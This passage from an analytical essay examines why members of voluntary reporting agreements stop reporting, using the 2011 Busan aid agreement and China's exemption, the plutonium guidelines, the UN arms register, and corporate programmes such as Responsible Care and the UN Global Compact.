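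The donors' score of 2 may be slightly too low. The Busan signatories gave themselves until June 2012 to choose indicators and reporting channels, and good choices could raise it by two or three points. The Paris signatories had also left work for later, with only five targets set when they signed, all preliminary, but they had already agreed on all 12 indicators. The donors also reaffirmed their Paris commitments at Busan, but this counts for less because the Paris targets had expired in 2010 and the new agreement dissolved the working party that collected the figures.

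De Renzio found hardly any commitments with dates in the Busan text outside the part on transparency. In that part, the signatories promised to publish detailed information on their aid in a common electronic format by the end of 2015. The format drew on a standard that a group of willing donors had already built outside the official talks.

### What China's refusal achieved

Because the organisers wanted a text that everyone could endorse, a reluctant participant could hold it up. Klingebiel and Leiderer, in a column for the German Development Institute, thought that China's refusal had nearly wrecked the summit. This situation is close to the one Underdal's law describes. China was a pivotal party because a global partnership on aid would have looked unconvincing without it.

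African governments had less leverage. Footnotes in the OECD's *Fifth Draft Outcome Document* (2011), dated 23 November, record that Rwanda and the African countries it represented could not confirm two paragraphs. They wanted donors to promise to use recipient governments' own systems by default, which they obtained, and to set a date for untying aid, which they did not.

China used its leverage to get an exemption for itself and did not ask for one for the Western donors. It called on them to fulfil their historical commitments and proposed amendments to stop them from using "effectiveness" as a reason to give less. Nothing in Bracho's account suggests that China wanted the donors to report less so that its own non-reporting would be less noticeable. The veto therefore explains the last column of the table much better than it explains the donors' two lost points.

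### Hiding behind China

The best-known explanation for the donors' retreat is *Will Donors Hide behind China?*, which the aid expert Owen Barder published three days before the text was adopted (Barder 2011). Barder noted that donors had promised improvements in Paris and Accra that they had proved unwilling to make, and that new providers such as China were unlikely to sign anything more demanding. He argued that donors could therefore accept a bland text, tell voters worried about China's growing role that they had drawn China into the system, and pretend to regret the concessions while being "privately relieved".

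Barder was making a prediction about motives, which donors have every reason to conceal. One way to test it is to look for a term that the donors dropped even though it would not have bound the newcomers. The deadline for untying aid is one such term. In the OECD's *Third Draft Outcome Document* (2011), dated 10 October, a clause in square brackets, which marked text not yet agreed, would have committed donors to untie all their aid by 2015. The clause covered only those who had already promised at Accra to untie more of their aid, so China could have signed without taking on any obligation under it. Negotiators still dropped the clause, which Sohn attributes to objections from the United States and Japan.

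Shortly before the Accra meeting, its draft was also disappointing, but a group of European development ministers then arrived and insisted on improvements, infuriating the officials who had spent months on the wording. China took part in that meeting too, and according to Bracho it seemed happy with the outcome, so its presence alone does not seem to have prevented a stronger text. Barder saw much less appetite for such a fight in 2011. Budgets were also tighter by then because of the European financial crisis, so the donors' enthusiasm was not the only difference between the two meetings.

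The argument fits some donors better than others. The European Commission defended the Paris principles as the best available and wanted to strengthen them. Klingebiel and Leiderer name France, the United States and Japan as donors that had always been reluctant about the Paris agenda, and an excuse would have been most useful to them. China had a similar suspicion that the donors were welcoming new providers in order to do less themselves.

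### What the organisers wanted

Barder also pointed out that the organisers had reasons to want a long list of signatories. South Korea had only recently joined the DAC, and closer ties with Asia's new donors would be a natural legacy for its conference. The DAC's members accounted for a shrinking share of global aid, and its staff of 150 could hope for "a new lease of life" if they hosted the dialogue between old and new donors. China, by contrast, apparently planned to send about six people and did not regard the declaration as important, which made it hard for the organisers to bargain with it.

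Bracho's account partly supports this. By the time the forum opened, its success seemed to depend on getting the big emerging powers to endorse the text, and Park had been determined from early on to involve them. But South Korea and the DAC's chair, Brian Atwood, favoured the middle course, under which the emerging powers would have had commitments of their own. They settled for the voluntary clause when almost no time was left.

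The officials also missed a chance to get firmer wording. At one stage China proposed language encouraging South-South providers to increase their efforts on transparency and predictability, each according to its circumstances. That would not have scored a point on the seven questions, but it would have been a start. The secretariat did not use it, and Bracho does not know why.

### Were the emerging powers donors?

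Much of the argument at Busan was about how to label countries, because a country's label determined its duties under the Paris system. Donors had to meet the targets on scheduling and untying aid. Recipients had duties mostly designed for poor countries with weak administrations, so these were irrelevant to China. If the emerging powers could establish that they were neither donors nor recipients, they would not have to argue against any particular reporting term.

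They had a good case on several counts. The newcomers had taken no part in the DAC's half century of decisions about what counts as aid and how to give it. They were also still developing countries with many poor citizens. And South-South cooperation has its own tradition, dating back to the Bandung Conference of 1955. Its supporters describe it as an exchange between equals that benefits both and comes without conditions, and they developed it partly in opposition to Western aid. Kharas explains that they consider the details a matter for the two governments involved.

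South-South cooperation was also modest in size. Kharas puts it at 10% to 15% of total official aid, but notes that this may understate its value, since an Indian teacher may do the same work as a Western contractor for a tenth of the price. Barder thought China gave less than Switzerland under the DAC's definition of aid. Most of China's involvement in poor countries consisted of trade credits on nearly commercial terms, which that definition excludes.

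These are good reasons for the newcomers to owe less than Western donors and to have a say in the rules, but weaker reasons for them not to report what they provide. Publishing the size of a loan costs very little compared with making the loan, and a finance ministry in Mali needs to know how much money is coming whether it comes from France or China. Bracho observes that the idea of an exchange between equals fits Peru and Ecuador much better than China and Mali. The recipient countries at Busan wanted commitments from every kind of provider, including the new ones.

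The final text describes China, India and Brazil as "providers of South-South development cooperation" who "remain developing countries", and does not call them donors. Dembowski, in *Inclusive partnership*, nevertheless took their endorsement to mean that they had officially acknowledged being donors. The negotiators left it to an interim group to work out in 2012 what these providers would do.

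### Did the newcomers cause the retreat?

The agreement plainly has its voluntary clause because of the newcomers. The timing of each change helps show whether they also caused the donors' own terms to weaken.

| Term | Draft of 10 October | Draft of 23 November | Final text, 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global indicators | Choose by June 2012 (in brackets) | Choose by June 2012 | Choose by June 2012 |
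| Global progress reports | Every year (in brackets) | "Periodically" | "Periodically" |
| Deadline for untying all aid | 2015 (in brackets) | None | None |
| Donors' plans for untying | Not mentioned | Review and publish in 2012 | Review in 2012 |
| Information on publicly funded aid | Publish the full range | Publish the full range | Publish the full range, subject to commercial sensitivity |

China's walkout and the bargain that brought it back cannot explain the missing indicators. The indicators were already missing on 10 October, more than two weeks before the sherpas first met, and the co-chairs had put off choosing them as early as June. The yearly reports and the untying deadline were gone by 23 November, before the forum opened and before anyone had won China over.

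The newcomers may still have influenced these changes, because negotiators can soften a text in anticipation of objections. The DAC had been trying to bring in the emerging powers since 2005, so the drafters probably knew roughly what China would refuse. But anticipation is a poor explanation for weakening terms that would never have applied to China, such as the untying deadline. The drafters could limit a term to the incumbents by beginning the sentence with "those of us who committed" at Accra. They did this for a promise to give recipients rolling spending plans for the next three to five years. That promise kept its 2013 deadline in every draft from October onwards and is in the text that China endorsed. The agreement could therefore hold incumbents to stronger terms than newcomers, and it did so where the incumbents were willing.

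The argument that widening membership weakens reporting fails at Busan because it assumes that no other arrangement is available, and one was. Its other premises fit the case better. All members endorsed one document, the newcomers refused to take on the donors' terms, and most incumbents badly wanted the newcomers' signatures.

The changes of the final week are harder to attribute to particular countries. Between 23 November and 1 December, the donors' promise to publish their plans for untying aid became a promise to review them, and a promise to monitor progress on peace and state-building in fragile countries was dropped. The exception for commercially sensitive information would have suited China, given its trade credits, but also any Western government with exporters to protect, and the drafts do not show who asked for it. These changes coincided with the bargaining over China's signature,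 which suggests a link but falls well short of proving one. The text also became firmer in places that week, including on the African countries' demand about using their own systems.

The reporting terms were weakened partly because the agenda changed. South Korea and the United States wanted to move from the effectiveness of aid to the effectiveness of development as a whole, including private investment, and critics of the Paris principles found them too technical and too remote from poverty reduction. Indicators about joint missions and procurement systems would have fit poorly with the new agenda. Kharas thought softer commitments were necessary to bring in more participants, and that the trade-off was worthwhile because the old agenda would otherwise have become irrelevant. Klingebiel and Leiderer were less sure that it made sense to ease the pressure on donors who had not yet met their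 existing commitments.

Without the newcomers, the donors would probably still have agreed to weaker terms than in 2005. They had missed nearly all their targets before China, India or Brazil endorsed anything at Busan, and several had never much liked the targets. But they would have had to explain a weaker text at home without any new signatories to point to. The newcomers' arrival spared them that and may have led them to drop more than they otherwise would have, though nobody can say how much more.

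## How reporting declines after non-reporting states join

The Busan signatories chose their indicators after signing, in the first half of 2012. Negotiators can strengthen a text after newcomers have signed it, but members can also behave worse under the stronger text. Incumbents may resent a burden that newcomers don't share and do less themselves. Newcomers may leave once others examine their conduct. Members may also shift from measuring results to discussing development in general, which is more pleasant and requires no commitments.

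Each of these would affect the figures differently. Resentment would reduce reporting. A departure can raise the reporting rate even if members file no more reports than before. For example, if nine of ten incumbents report and three non-reporting newcomers leave, the overall rate rises from 69% to 90%. A drift towards discussion may not change the number of reports, since members can keep filing reports that nobody acts on.

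### The Korean deal

On 21 May 2012 South Korea circulated a note to the group settling the rules of the new aid partnership. It concerned the "Southern providers", meaning China, India, Brazil and other developing countries that give substantial help to poorer ones. Under the note they were "not expected to participate in the global system" of monitoring for the time being. They would decide later, through their own "sovereign processes", whether to join any part of it, and could meanwhile report on themselves. Bracho calls this the Korean deal. Brazil helped prepare it, and India endorsed it without ruling out monitoring later.

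The old working party adopted the rules in Paris that June and then dissolved itself. Its successor was the Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation, with a secretariat drawn from the OECD and the UN Development Programme. Bracho explains in a later essay that the partnership monitored ten commitments, five for providers of aid, three for recipients and two apparently for both. Rounds of monitoring followed about every two years. On the seven questions, the traditional donors' terms rose from 2 points to 5 because they now had definite indicators, a rough reporting interval and a body to receive the data, while the Southern providers' terms stayed at 0.

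Bracho is the main source for what happened next. He represented Mexico in the group that adopted the Korean deal, and Mexico had championed lighter commitments for Southern providers as the middle course. He then worked for Mexico's aid agency, and in 2013 he moved to the donors' secretariat, where he joined the team responsible for the partnership. His account is unusually well informed, but he has an interest in showing that the middle course could have worked.

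The deal depended on the Southern providers writing their own commitments and on the partnership leaving them out of its monitoring until they did. The note included no deadline or location for writing those commitments.

The task was difficult because nobody had settled which countries counted as Southern providers, or how to put a money value on help they often gave in kind, such as training or officials' time. The countries concerned launched several initiatives to work out a common position, with few results. China, India and Brazil also declined the two seats that the partnership had reserved for countries that both give and receive aid. The seats went to Indonesia and Peru, which were more interested in exchanging technical knowledge among developing countries.

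Meanwhile most of the people who had made the bargain moved to other jobs, including Brian Atwood, Enna Park, and the Chinese and Brazilian officials who had supported the Busan text. Andrew Mitchell was due to become one of the partnership's three ministerial co-chairs but changed jobs before he could start. The ministers who became co-chairs had their own priorities. Britain's focused on the private sector, Indonesia's on knowledge-sharing and Nigeria's on tax collection in poor countries. By early 2014 the Southern providers' commitments had not advanced.

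### China and India in the tables

The first monitoring report broke the other half of the deal. Eleven recipient governments had reported data on aid from China, five on aid from India and three on aid from Turkey. The secretariat published these figures alongside those for other providers, and the emerging powers appeared in five of the report's seven provider tables. The secretariat acknowledged in a footnote that Southern providers were not expected to take part. The Korean deal had covered what Southern providers would report, but its drafters had not considered what recipients might report about them. Bracho thinks the secretariat could hardly have suppressed information that recipients had supplied in good faith, but that publishing it broke the spirit of the deal.

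China and India therefore remained non-reporters, but the partnership was still monitoring them. This is possible wherever a transaction has two sides. For example, a ministry in Mali that receives a Chinese loan can report it without any action from China.

The partnership held its first ministerial meeting in Mexico City on 15 and 16 April 2014. Four days before it opened, China, India and Brazil announced that they would not endorse the draft communiqué as it stood. China then demanded that Mexico delete a paragraph on passing the meeting's results to UN negotiations, and finalize the text before the meeting began. Mexico could not agree because it had already promised a last round of talks at the meeting. China and India stayed away, and Brazil attended only as an observer. According to Bracho's accounts, the later of which dates from several years after the meeting, none of the three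 has returned as a participant.

Bracho argues that the three countries wanted recognition as something other than donors, and that the monitoring, which listed them in the donors' tables, was probably the deciding factor in their departure. But he also reports that neither side seemed to care about the monitoring, or even to notice it. He therefore infers its effect from what China and India lost, not from anything they said about the report.

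The dates also fit poorly with his explanation, because if the tables were decisive, China took more than a month to react. The partnership's steering committee approved the findings in mid-February. On 3 March China told a meeting of donors that it fully supported the preparations for Mexico, though it wanted better wording on how its aid differed from theirs. Three weeks later a Chinese government-linked research institute helped host a preparatory workshop in Beijing.

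China and India also thought the partnership was spreading Western ideas about human rights and democracy, and they did not want its agreements to influence the UN talks on new development goals. An Indian newspaper, apparently briefed by officials, listed both concerns when it reported the boycott. The two countries also often objected that the partnership was not a UN body, although it had not been one when they endorsed the Busan text either.

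One episode does suggest a dislike of reporting itself. While negotiating the communiqué, Brazil proposed that countries cooperating with other developing countries should improve the information available on the scope, results and impact of their work. Bracho describes this as the first concrete commitment a major Southern provider had offered. China opposed it, and the sentence stayed in the final text only because China did not endorse that text.

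### The donors' own wish for looser terms

The donors had suspected at Busan that differentiated obligations would leave them with all the work. By 2014, according to Bracho, some of them also no longer wanted their own commitments, which they saw as a burden made worse by unfair competition from countries that had none. A donor that promises to untie its aid gives up contracts for its own companies, while China can lend money for a railway and have Chinese firms build it.

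Clear differentiation would have made this problem worse for donors by defining exactly what they owed. They preferred a single loose category of "providers", each promising what it liked. In the talks on the Mexico communiqué, the United States opposed even a mild reference to aid targets. Donors also objected to a phrase describing their aid as the main source of international development assistance, though they would have accepted it as a plain fact a few years earlier.

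Brazil and Argentina wanted the stronger phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". They expected to win it at the UN and feared that the weaker Busan wording would make that harder, so they preferred no mention of differentiation at all. The donors readily agreed. The meeting produced no firm new commitments, only an annex of voluntary initiatives. At the next meeting, in Nairobi in 2016, the text no longer gave Southern providers a separate category.

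Bracho describes a wider shift in the same direction, which other scholars call Southernisation. Traditional donors began to speak of "cooperation" and "mutual benefit", and became more willing to mix aid with profitable trade and investment. He says these donors have made no significant new collective commitments since 2008.

This looks like the resentment mechanism, but the missed Paris targets show that the donors' reluctance began before Busan. Devpolicy Blog's *Burden-shedding* (2025) gives reason to doubt that the United States, the largest donor, ever cared much about the rules. It describes the country as mainly interested in spreading the cost of aid, largely uninterested in good practice such as untying, and unembarrassed by how little it gave relative to its income. A government like that may complain about free riders without having intended to do more itself.

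### Bracho's burden-sharing game

Bracho explains why the compromise collapsed using a small game between traditional donors, Southern providers and recipient countries. A provider gives up 5 units of national benefit if it keeps the full set of commitments and 2 if it keeps a lighter set. Recipients gain whatever the providers give up. The numbers are arbitrary, as Bracho says, but their order matters.

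| Outcome | Cost to donors | Cost to Southern providers | Benefit to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only donors have commitments | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All providers have full commitments | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Southern providers have lighter commitments | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Nobody has commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each provider prefers the outcome with the lowest cost to itself and, when costs are equal, the one that helps recipients most. Donors therefore rank no commitments first. The other three outcomes each cost them 5, so they rank full commitments for everybody second, lighter commitments for Southern providers third, and commitments for donors alone last. Southern providers rank commitments for donors alone first, then no commitments for anybody, then lighter commitments for themselves, and full commitments last.

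Donors now refuse to make commitments alone, and Southern providers refuse full commitments. The two remaining outcomes are no commitments for anyone and lighter commitments for Southern providers. If the two groups bargain without the recipients, both prefer no commitments, because that outcome requires nothing of them. Recipients would get nothing from it, so they will block it if they have a veto. That leaves lighter commitments for Southern providers, which is no group's first choice but was the compromise reached at Busan.

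On this account, the compromise failed because recipients had too little power to defend it. Bracho's later essay adds that they had mixed feelings about defending it. Recipients sometimes asked China and others to be more transparent, and they supplied the data for the 2014 report. But many liked having rival providers to choose from, as they had during the Cold War. They were also reluctant to divide developing countries into two camps, and they mostly stayed out of the dispute over wording at Busan and Mexico City.

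The game doesn't fully explain why the newcomers mattered. Commitments lower the donors' payoff by 5 whether or not newcomers take on some of their own, so donors would be 5 better off without them even if China had never given any aid. The table leaves out whatever made the commitments worth keeping before the newcomers arrived. Bracho partly explains this in his discussion of fairness and competition.

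The argument depends on donors disliking a heavier burden than their rivals carry. Suppose a donor's promises impose a burden of 5, and it values keeping them at 6, perhaps because voters or recipients think well of it for doing so. Suppose it also feels a loss of 0.3 for every unit by which its burden exceeds a rival's. With no rivals, the donor keeps its promises because 6 exceeds 5. If a newcomer with no commitments arrives, the donor's total burden rises to 5 + (0.3 × 5) = 6.5, and it stops keeping its promises. If the newcomer accepts the lighter set of commitments, which has a burden of 2, the total is 5 + (0.3 × 3) = 5.9, and the donor still keeps its promises.

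A donor that values its promises at only 4 gives up in every case, even when there are no newcomers. The missed Paris targets suggest that several donors were like this, and the newcomers did not change what these donors wanted to do, though they may have given them an excuse. The resentment argument applies only to donors that were close to indifferent, and Bracho's evidence does not show how many there were.

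### From results to discussion

The partnership's mandate gave it two tasks about commitments and two about exchanging knowledge and maintaining political interest. Bracho argues that the second pair came to dominate. The move from "aid effectiveness" to "development effectiveness" opened the agenda to almost any subject, including youth and domestic taxation, where the partnership could hardly measure anyone's performance. Charities and companies also took part, and they tended to discuss what governments should do for them rather than what they would commit to do themselves.

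Constantine, Shankland and Gu welcomed the change in a 2015 paper that Bracho answers. They thought the partnership's real strength was as a lively forum, and that dropping government-to-government commitments might bring the emerging powers back. Bracho agrees that this could work but thinks it would sacrifice too much, because recipients wanted firm commitments.

The newcomers were only partly responsible for this. Organisers had broadened the agenda partly to attract them and partly to attract businesses and charities, and China and India barely took part in running the partnership. Measurement also continued. The Nairobi text set out some commitments for each group of members, and the partnership's leaders decided to keep monitoring at the centre of its work.

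### Who took part, from 2014 to 2026

Participation rose in the two rounds after the quarrel of 2014, which suggests that the quarrel did not discourage others from reporting. About 46 recipient governments took part in the 2014 round and 81 in the 2016 round. The OECD's *Overview of the 2018 Global Partnership Monitoring Round* reports a record 86 countries and territories for the third round.

Participation later fell. The OECD's *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective* (2026) draws on data from 44 recipient governments for the 2023–26 round, about half the 2018 number. The Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation's *Past Monitoring Rounds* explains that the organisers overhauled the exercise between the two rounds, so the figures do not measure quite the same thing. Falling aid may also have reduced participation towards the end of the 2023–26 round. According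 to the Global Policy Forum (2026), OECD data show that aid fell by more than 23% in 2025, and a government that expects less aid has less reason to spend staff time on assessing its quality.

These totals count recipients, but the resentment argument is about donors. The number of donors and other development partners fell much less, from over 100 in 2018 (Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation, *Making development co-operation more effective*, 2019) to 93 in the latest round. Even this fall may not mean that any donor refused to report, since a donor that works in only a few countries could drop out of the count if none of those countries took part.

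The 2026 report's findings are mixed. More development partners now report to global information systems, which counts against a general decline in donor reporting. But donors seem to have become more open to researchers who use these systems than to parliaments in the countries receiving aid. Fewer than two-thirds of donors publish their country strategies, and they report only partially to recipient governments' databases. The share of aid recorded in recipients' budgets fell from 61% in 2018 to 41% in 2026.

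The fall in the budget figure may partly reflect which countries took part, because 86 did so in one round and 44 in the other. If the countries that dropped out had been unusually good at recording aid, the average would have fallen even if nothing had changed among those that stayed. The OECD also found that 62% of 52 countries, 24 of them donors, reported a decline on a UN indicator of progress in the frameworks for monitoring development effectiveness. This is worrying, but the indicator combines reporting with other kinds of conduct.

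The untied share of aid is a better test of resentment because it covers only members of the donors' committee, nearly all of them incumbents. That share of their bilateral aid fell slightly, from 82% in 2017 to 79% in 2024. Donors who felt badly undercut by Chinese tied lending could have retaliated by tying much more of their own aid, but according to the official figures they did not. However, this is evidence about donors' conduct, not their reporting, and a donor can describe its aid as untied while still favouring its own companies.

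Determining whether reporting fell across the partnership because the same participants reported less or because the mix of participants changed would require a list of which donors reported in which countries in every round. The partnership offers a database of its first three rounds, which would allow this comparison for 2014 to 2018. The method changed later, so it is much harder to extend the comparison to 2026, when the decline is largest.

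### Plutonium: one silence among nine

An agreement that never added members offers a simpler test of whether one member's failure to report leads others to stop. Plutonium, which forms in nuclear reactors, can fuel a power station or a bomb. In late 1997 Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, Britain and the United States adopted common guidelines for managing their civil plutonium. They announced this in notes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material. The notes appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies Regarding the Management* (1998), known as INFCIRC/549. The governments promised to provide regular information on their plutonium and asked the agency to circulate it to all its members.

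China's promise was narrower from the start. Most of the notes contain a general undertaking to publish information on how the government manages its plutonium. China's note limits this undertaking to two items in the guidelines, occasional statements of national strategy and a yearly statement of plutonium holdings. It leaves out a third item, an estimate of the plutonium in spent fuel. China also said it would count plutonium released from its weapons programme only after moving it to peaceful uses, and Russia made the same reservation. The members thus had slightly different obligations under a shared text, but these differences did not weaken the incumbents' own terms.

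China reported its plutonium stock for years. The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning Its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2016) contains its figures for the end of 2015. The last Chinese declaration that nuclear analysts cite is for 2016, when the stock was about 41 kilograms. China then stopped reporting, while it was building up its capacity to extract plutonium from spent fuel.

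No new states joined, so any fall in the reporting rate comes from founding members that stopped reporting. One of the nine, China, did so, which lowers the rate from 100% to 89% if all the others continued. Britain, France and Japan, whose civil stocks are far larger than the one China last declared, kept publishing figures in the following years. A complete answer would require the filing dates of all eight remaining states up to the present, including any late filings. But if members reported only because the others did, one would expect reporting to collapse rapidly after China stopped, and it did not.

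The result may apply mainly to reporting that takes little effort. Belgium, Germany and Britain mentioned in their 1997 notes that European inspectors already oversaw their nuclear material, so they had to keep the figures anyway. Publishing them took little extra work, and China's silence gave it no commercial advantage over those who published. Aid donors, by contrast, lost contracts and influence by keeping their promises. The resentment mechanism should be stronger where keeping the promise requires sacrifice than where members only have to publish a number they already hold.

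### Arms transfers and the Taiwan entries

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a much larger case. The General Assembly set it up in December 1991, after Iraq's arms purchases alarmed governments during the Gulf crisis. The Assembly asks every UN member to report voluntarily each year how many heavy weapons it has exported and imported, in seven categories such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. As with aid, each transfer involves two parties, so a buyer's report can reveal a sale that the seller does not report.

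China reported in the Register's early years, then suspended its participation in the late 1990s. Its stated reason was that the United States had listed arms sales to Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and objected to it being treated like a state in a UN document. China resumed reporting in 2007, saying that the United States had stopped listing these sales.

China's absence does not seem to have discouraged other states from reporting. More than 90 states reported in a typical year of the 1990s, and the number peaked at about 125 in the early 2000s, during China's suspension. The long decline came mostly after China had returned. In several years since the early 2010s, fewer than half as many states have reported as at the peak. If China's absence had led other states to stop reporting, the decline should have come mostly during the suspension.

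The Register was open to all UN members from the beginning, so widening membership cannot explain the decline either. Changes in which states report do help explain it, because the total counts every report equally. Many small states buy and sell no heavy weapons in a given year and can take part by sending a "nil" return. UN officials encouraged these returns, which raised the total in the years when reporting was high, but many of these states later stopped sending them. When a state with no arms trade stops reporting, the total falls by one, just as it would if a major exporter stopped.

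The states that stopped sending nil returns were nevertheless existing participants, so their silence counts as reporting decay. Other governments lost much less information than the participation figures suggest, because most of the largest exporters kept reporting. A count of participants treats a missing nil return the same as an unreported shipment of tanks. Measuring the loss properly would require tracking the states that reported in the 1990s year by year and comparing their reports with independent estimates of the arms trade.

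## Why companies that do not disclose join voluntary programmes

China could refuse the donors' reporting terms at Busan because the organisers badly wanted its signature. Few companies have that much leverage over a voluntary programme, yet companies with poor records often want to join one. Membership puts them on the same list as companies with good records, and if nobody checks what members do, it requires very little of them.

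Economists call it adverse selection when an insurer that charges everybody the same premium and asks no questions about health attracts a lot of sick customers. A voluntary programme can have the same problem, because every member gets the same label, such as a logo or a place on a public list, whether or not it does what the label stands for. Companies with something to hide may also need the label more. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) argues that heavy polluters gain more from being able to claim after an accident that they followed an accepted code, because they face more lawsuits and campaigns. Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which a company joins in good faith and then does less once it has the label.

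### A label that nobody checks

Suppose customers know what share of a programme's members comply with its rules, but not which ones. The label is worth 12 times that share to each member, and complying costs 5. Ten companies start the programme and comply, and others then join without complying.

| Membership | Share complying | Value of label | Net gain, compliers | Net gain, non-compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
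| 10 compliers | 100% | 12 | 7 | none yet |
| 10 non-compliers join | 50% | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 more non-compliers join | 40% | 4.8 | −0.2 | 4.8 |
| Programme expels 9 that sent no report | 62.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Programme expels the other 6 | 100% | 12 | 7 | none left |

Each honest company could have gained by cheating from the first day. If one of the original ten had quietly stopped complying, the label would still have been worth 10.8, and the company would have kept all of it instead of netting 7. Perhaps managers complied because they believed in the rules or feared a leak. By the third row, however, a company that keeps complying loses 0.2, so it would do better to leave and get zero. It would do better still to stay and stop complying, which would bring it about 4.3. If all ten stop complying, the label is worthless to everybody.

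Reporting among existing members could decline in this way without any of the resentment that Bracho describes among aid donors. The honest companies stop reporting because the newcomers have eroded the good reputation that made their effort worthwhile.

The fourth row shows what happens if the programme requires a report and expels members that don't send one. Nine of the fifteen non-compliers send nothing and are expelled, while the other six send vague reports. Honest members are better off again, but so are the six, whose gain rises from 4.8 to 7.5 because the worst members have left. The label recovers its full value only if someone checks the reports and the programme expels those six too.

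The checks can deter cheating without catching every cheat. If an expelled company gets nothing from the label, one of the ten original members, which would gain 10.8 from cheating and 7 from complying, does better to comply once its chance of being caught exceeds about 35%. An outsider that cannot comply has less to lose, so it may still join and risk being caught, unless a public expulsion would hurt it more than never having joined.

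### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, including "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company chose how much to reduce. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the result to the association, with no outside check. When King and Lenox wrote about the programme, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

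King and Lenox could see what the programme did not check, because federal law had required many American plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with what was expected for its size and branch of the industry.

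Companies that polluted more than expected, and those in dirtier branches of the industry, were more likely to be members. This fits adverse selection but does not prove that they joined to hide their pollution. Dirtier companies may also have joined because they had more to learn from better-run ones, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. Large companies and those with well-known names also joined more often, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

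The number of member companies in the study grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox found little evidence that Responsible Care's late joiners differed from its founders, or that dirty companies were rushing in or clean ones leaving. The programme had attracted poor performers from its first year, so its expansion cannot explain why it achieved so little. Late joiners still attract suspicion, as did the developers that signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments after the first group.

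Members reduced their emissions, relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members did. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but this method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. A comparison of total emissions before and after 1990 gave a firmer result. The yearly rate of improvement rose by roughly 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members, and such a gap remained under the same control. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public pressure onto companies outside it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully claim progress while doing no better than non-members.

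### After outside certification

The chemical industry changed its Responsible Care programme. In 2002 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported the industry's reply to the research that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party checks. From 2005 every Responsible Care company had to obtain outside certification.

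Early evidence suggested that third-party monitoring might fill this gap. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) cites a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members began to pollute less than non-members once monitoring started. But the published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found a statistically insignificant average effect.

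The statistically insignificant average effect counts against the idea that hiring auditors is enough to make a programme work, though it does not rule out a modest benefit, or a larger one at some plants. The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. If a programme's commitment is as shallow as having a plan for reducing waste, an auditor can accurately confirm that the plan exists while the plant emits as much as before.

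### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, which started in 2000, has much lower requirements. A company's chief executive writes a letter supporting its principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and the company then reports its progress every year. The *2026 Annual Letter to UN Global Compact Participants* (Ojiambo, 2026) says the Compact has more than 20,000 member companies in over 160 countries.

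The Compact is stricter about missed reports than it used to be. According to Berliner and Prakash, a new member could at first go four years without reporting before the Compact removed it, and a 2009 policy change cut this to two years. Under the rules in force since March 2024, set out in the UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Note*, the Compact lists a company that misses the 31 July deadline as "non-communicating" on its website, and removes the company if it has not reported by 31 December.

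The Compact does carry out this threat. It first removed companies in January 2008, when it delisted 394, CSRwire reported. In 2014 it expelled 657, although Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014* notes that more companies were still joining than leaving. By June 2026 the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* listed 20,671 names, about as many as the number of companies that currently belong. That total covers every reason for removal and includes some non-business members. The August 2024 version of the list counted only removals for failure to report and already had 16,095.

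Many more companies could be removed this winter. On 20 August 2026, three weeks after the reporting deadline, the UN Global Compact listed 4,941 members as non-communicating. By 4 September its *Non-Communicating Participants* list had 4,694, so some were filing late. Its *2026 Step by Step CoP Submission Guide* gives 1 January 2027 as the date for removing companies that still have not reported. The UN Global Compact says a removed company can come back if it pays any outstanding fees, files a report and sends a letter of recommitment.

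The Compact's terms score 6 on the seven questions, more than the Paris Declaration or any version of the Busan agreement. They lose the point for having a checker because, as Berliner and Prakash report, neither the Compact nor anyone it appointed verified what members wrote. This puts the Compact in the fourth row of the label example. Common Dreams (2011) reported a similar complaint from UN inspectors. The Compact answered that it had excluded more than 2,000 companies, but the inspectors objected that it lacked adequate entry criteria and effective monitoring.

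Berliner and Prakash tested how membership affected companies' conduct, using data on nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on human rights and environmental measures that are expensive to improve, and better only on superficial ones. To separate the effect of joining from differences in who joined, the researchers compared changes over time and matched members with similar non-members. They also used a statistical technique meant to isolate the part of membership unrelated to a company's own conduct, but none of these methods is foolproof. The study covers only American companies and ends before the current rules on failing to report, though a company could have satisfied those rules by filing a bland report on time.

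### Standards and swords

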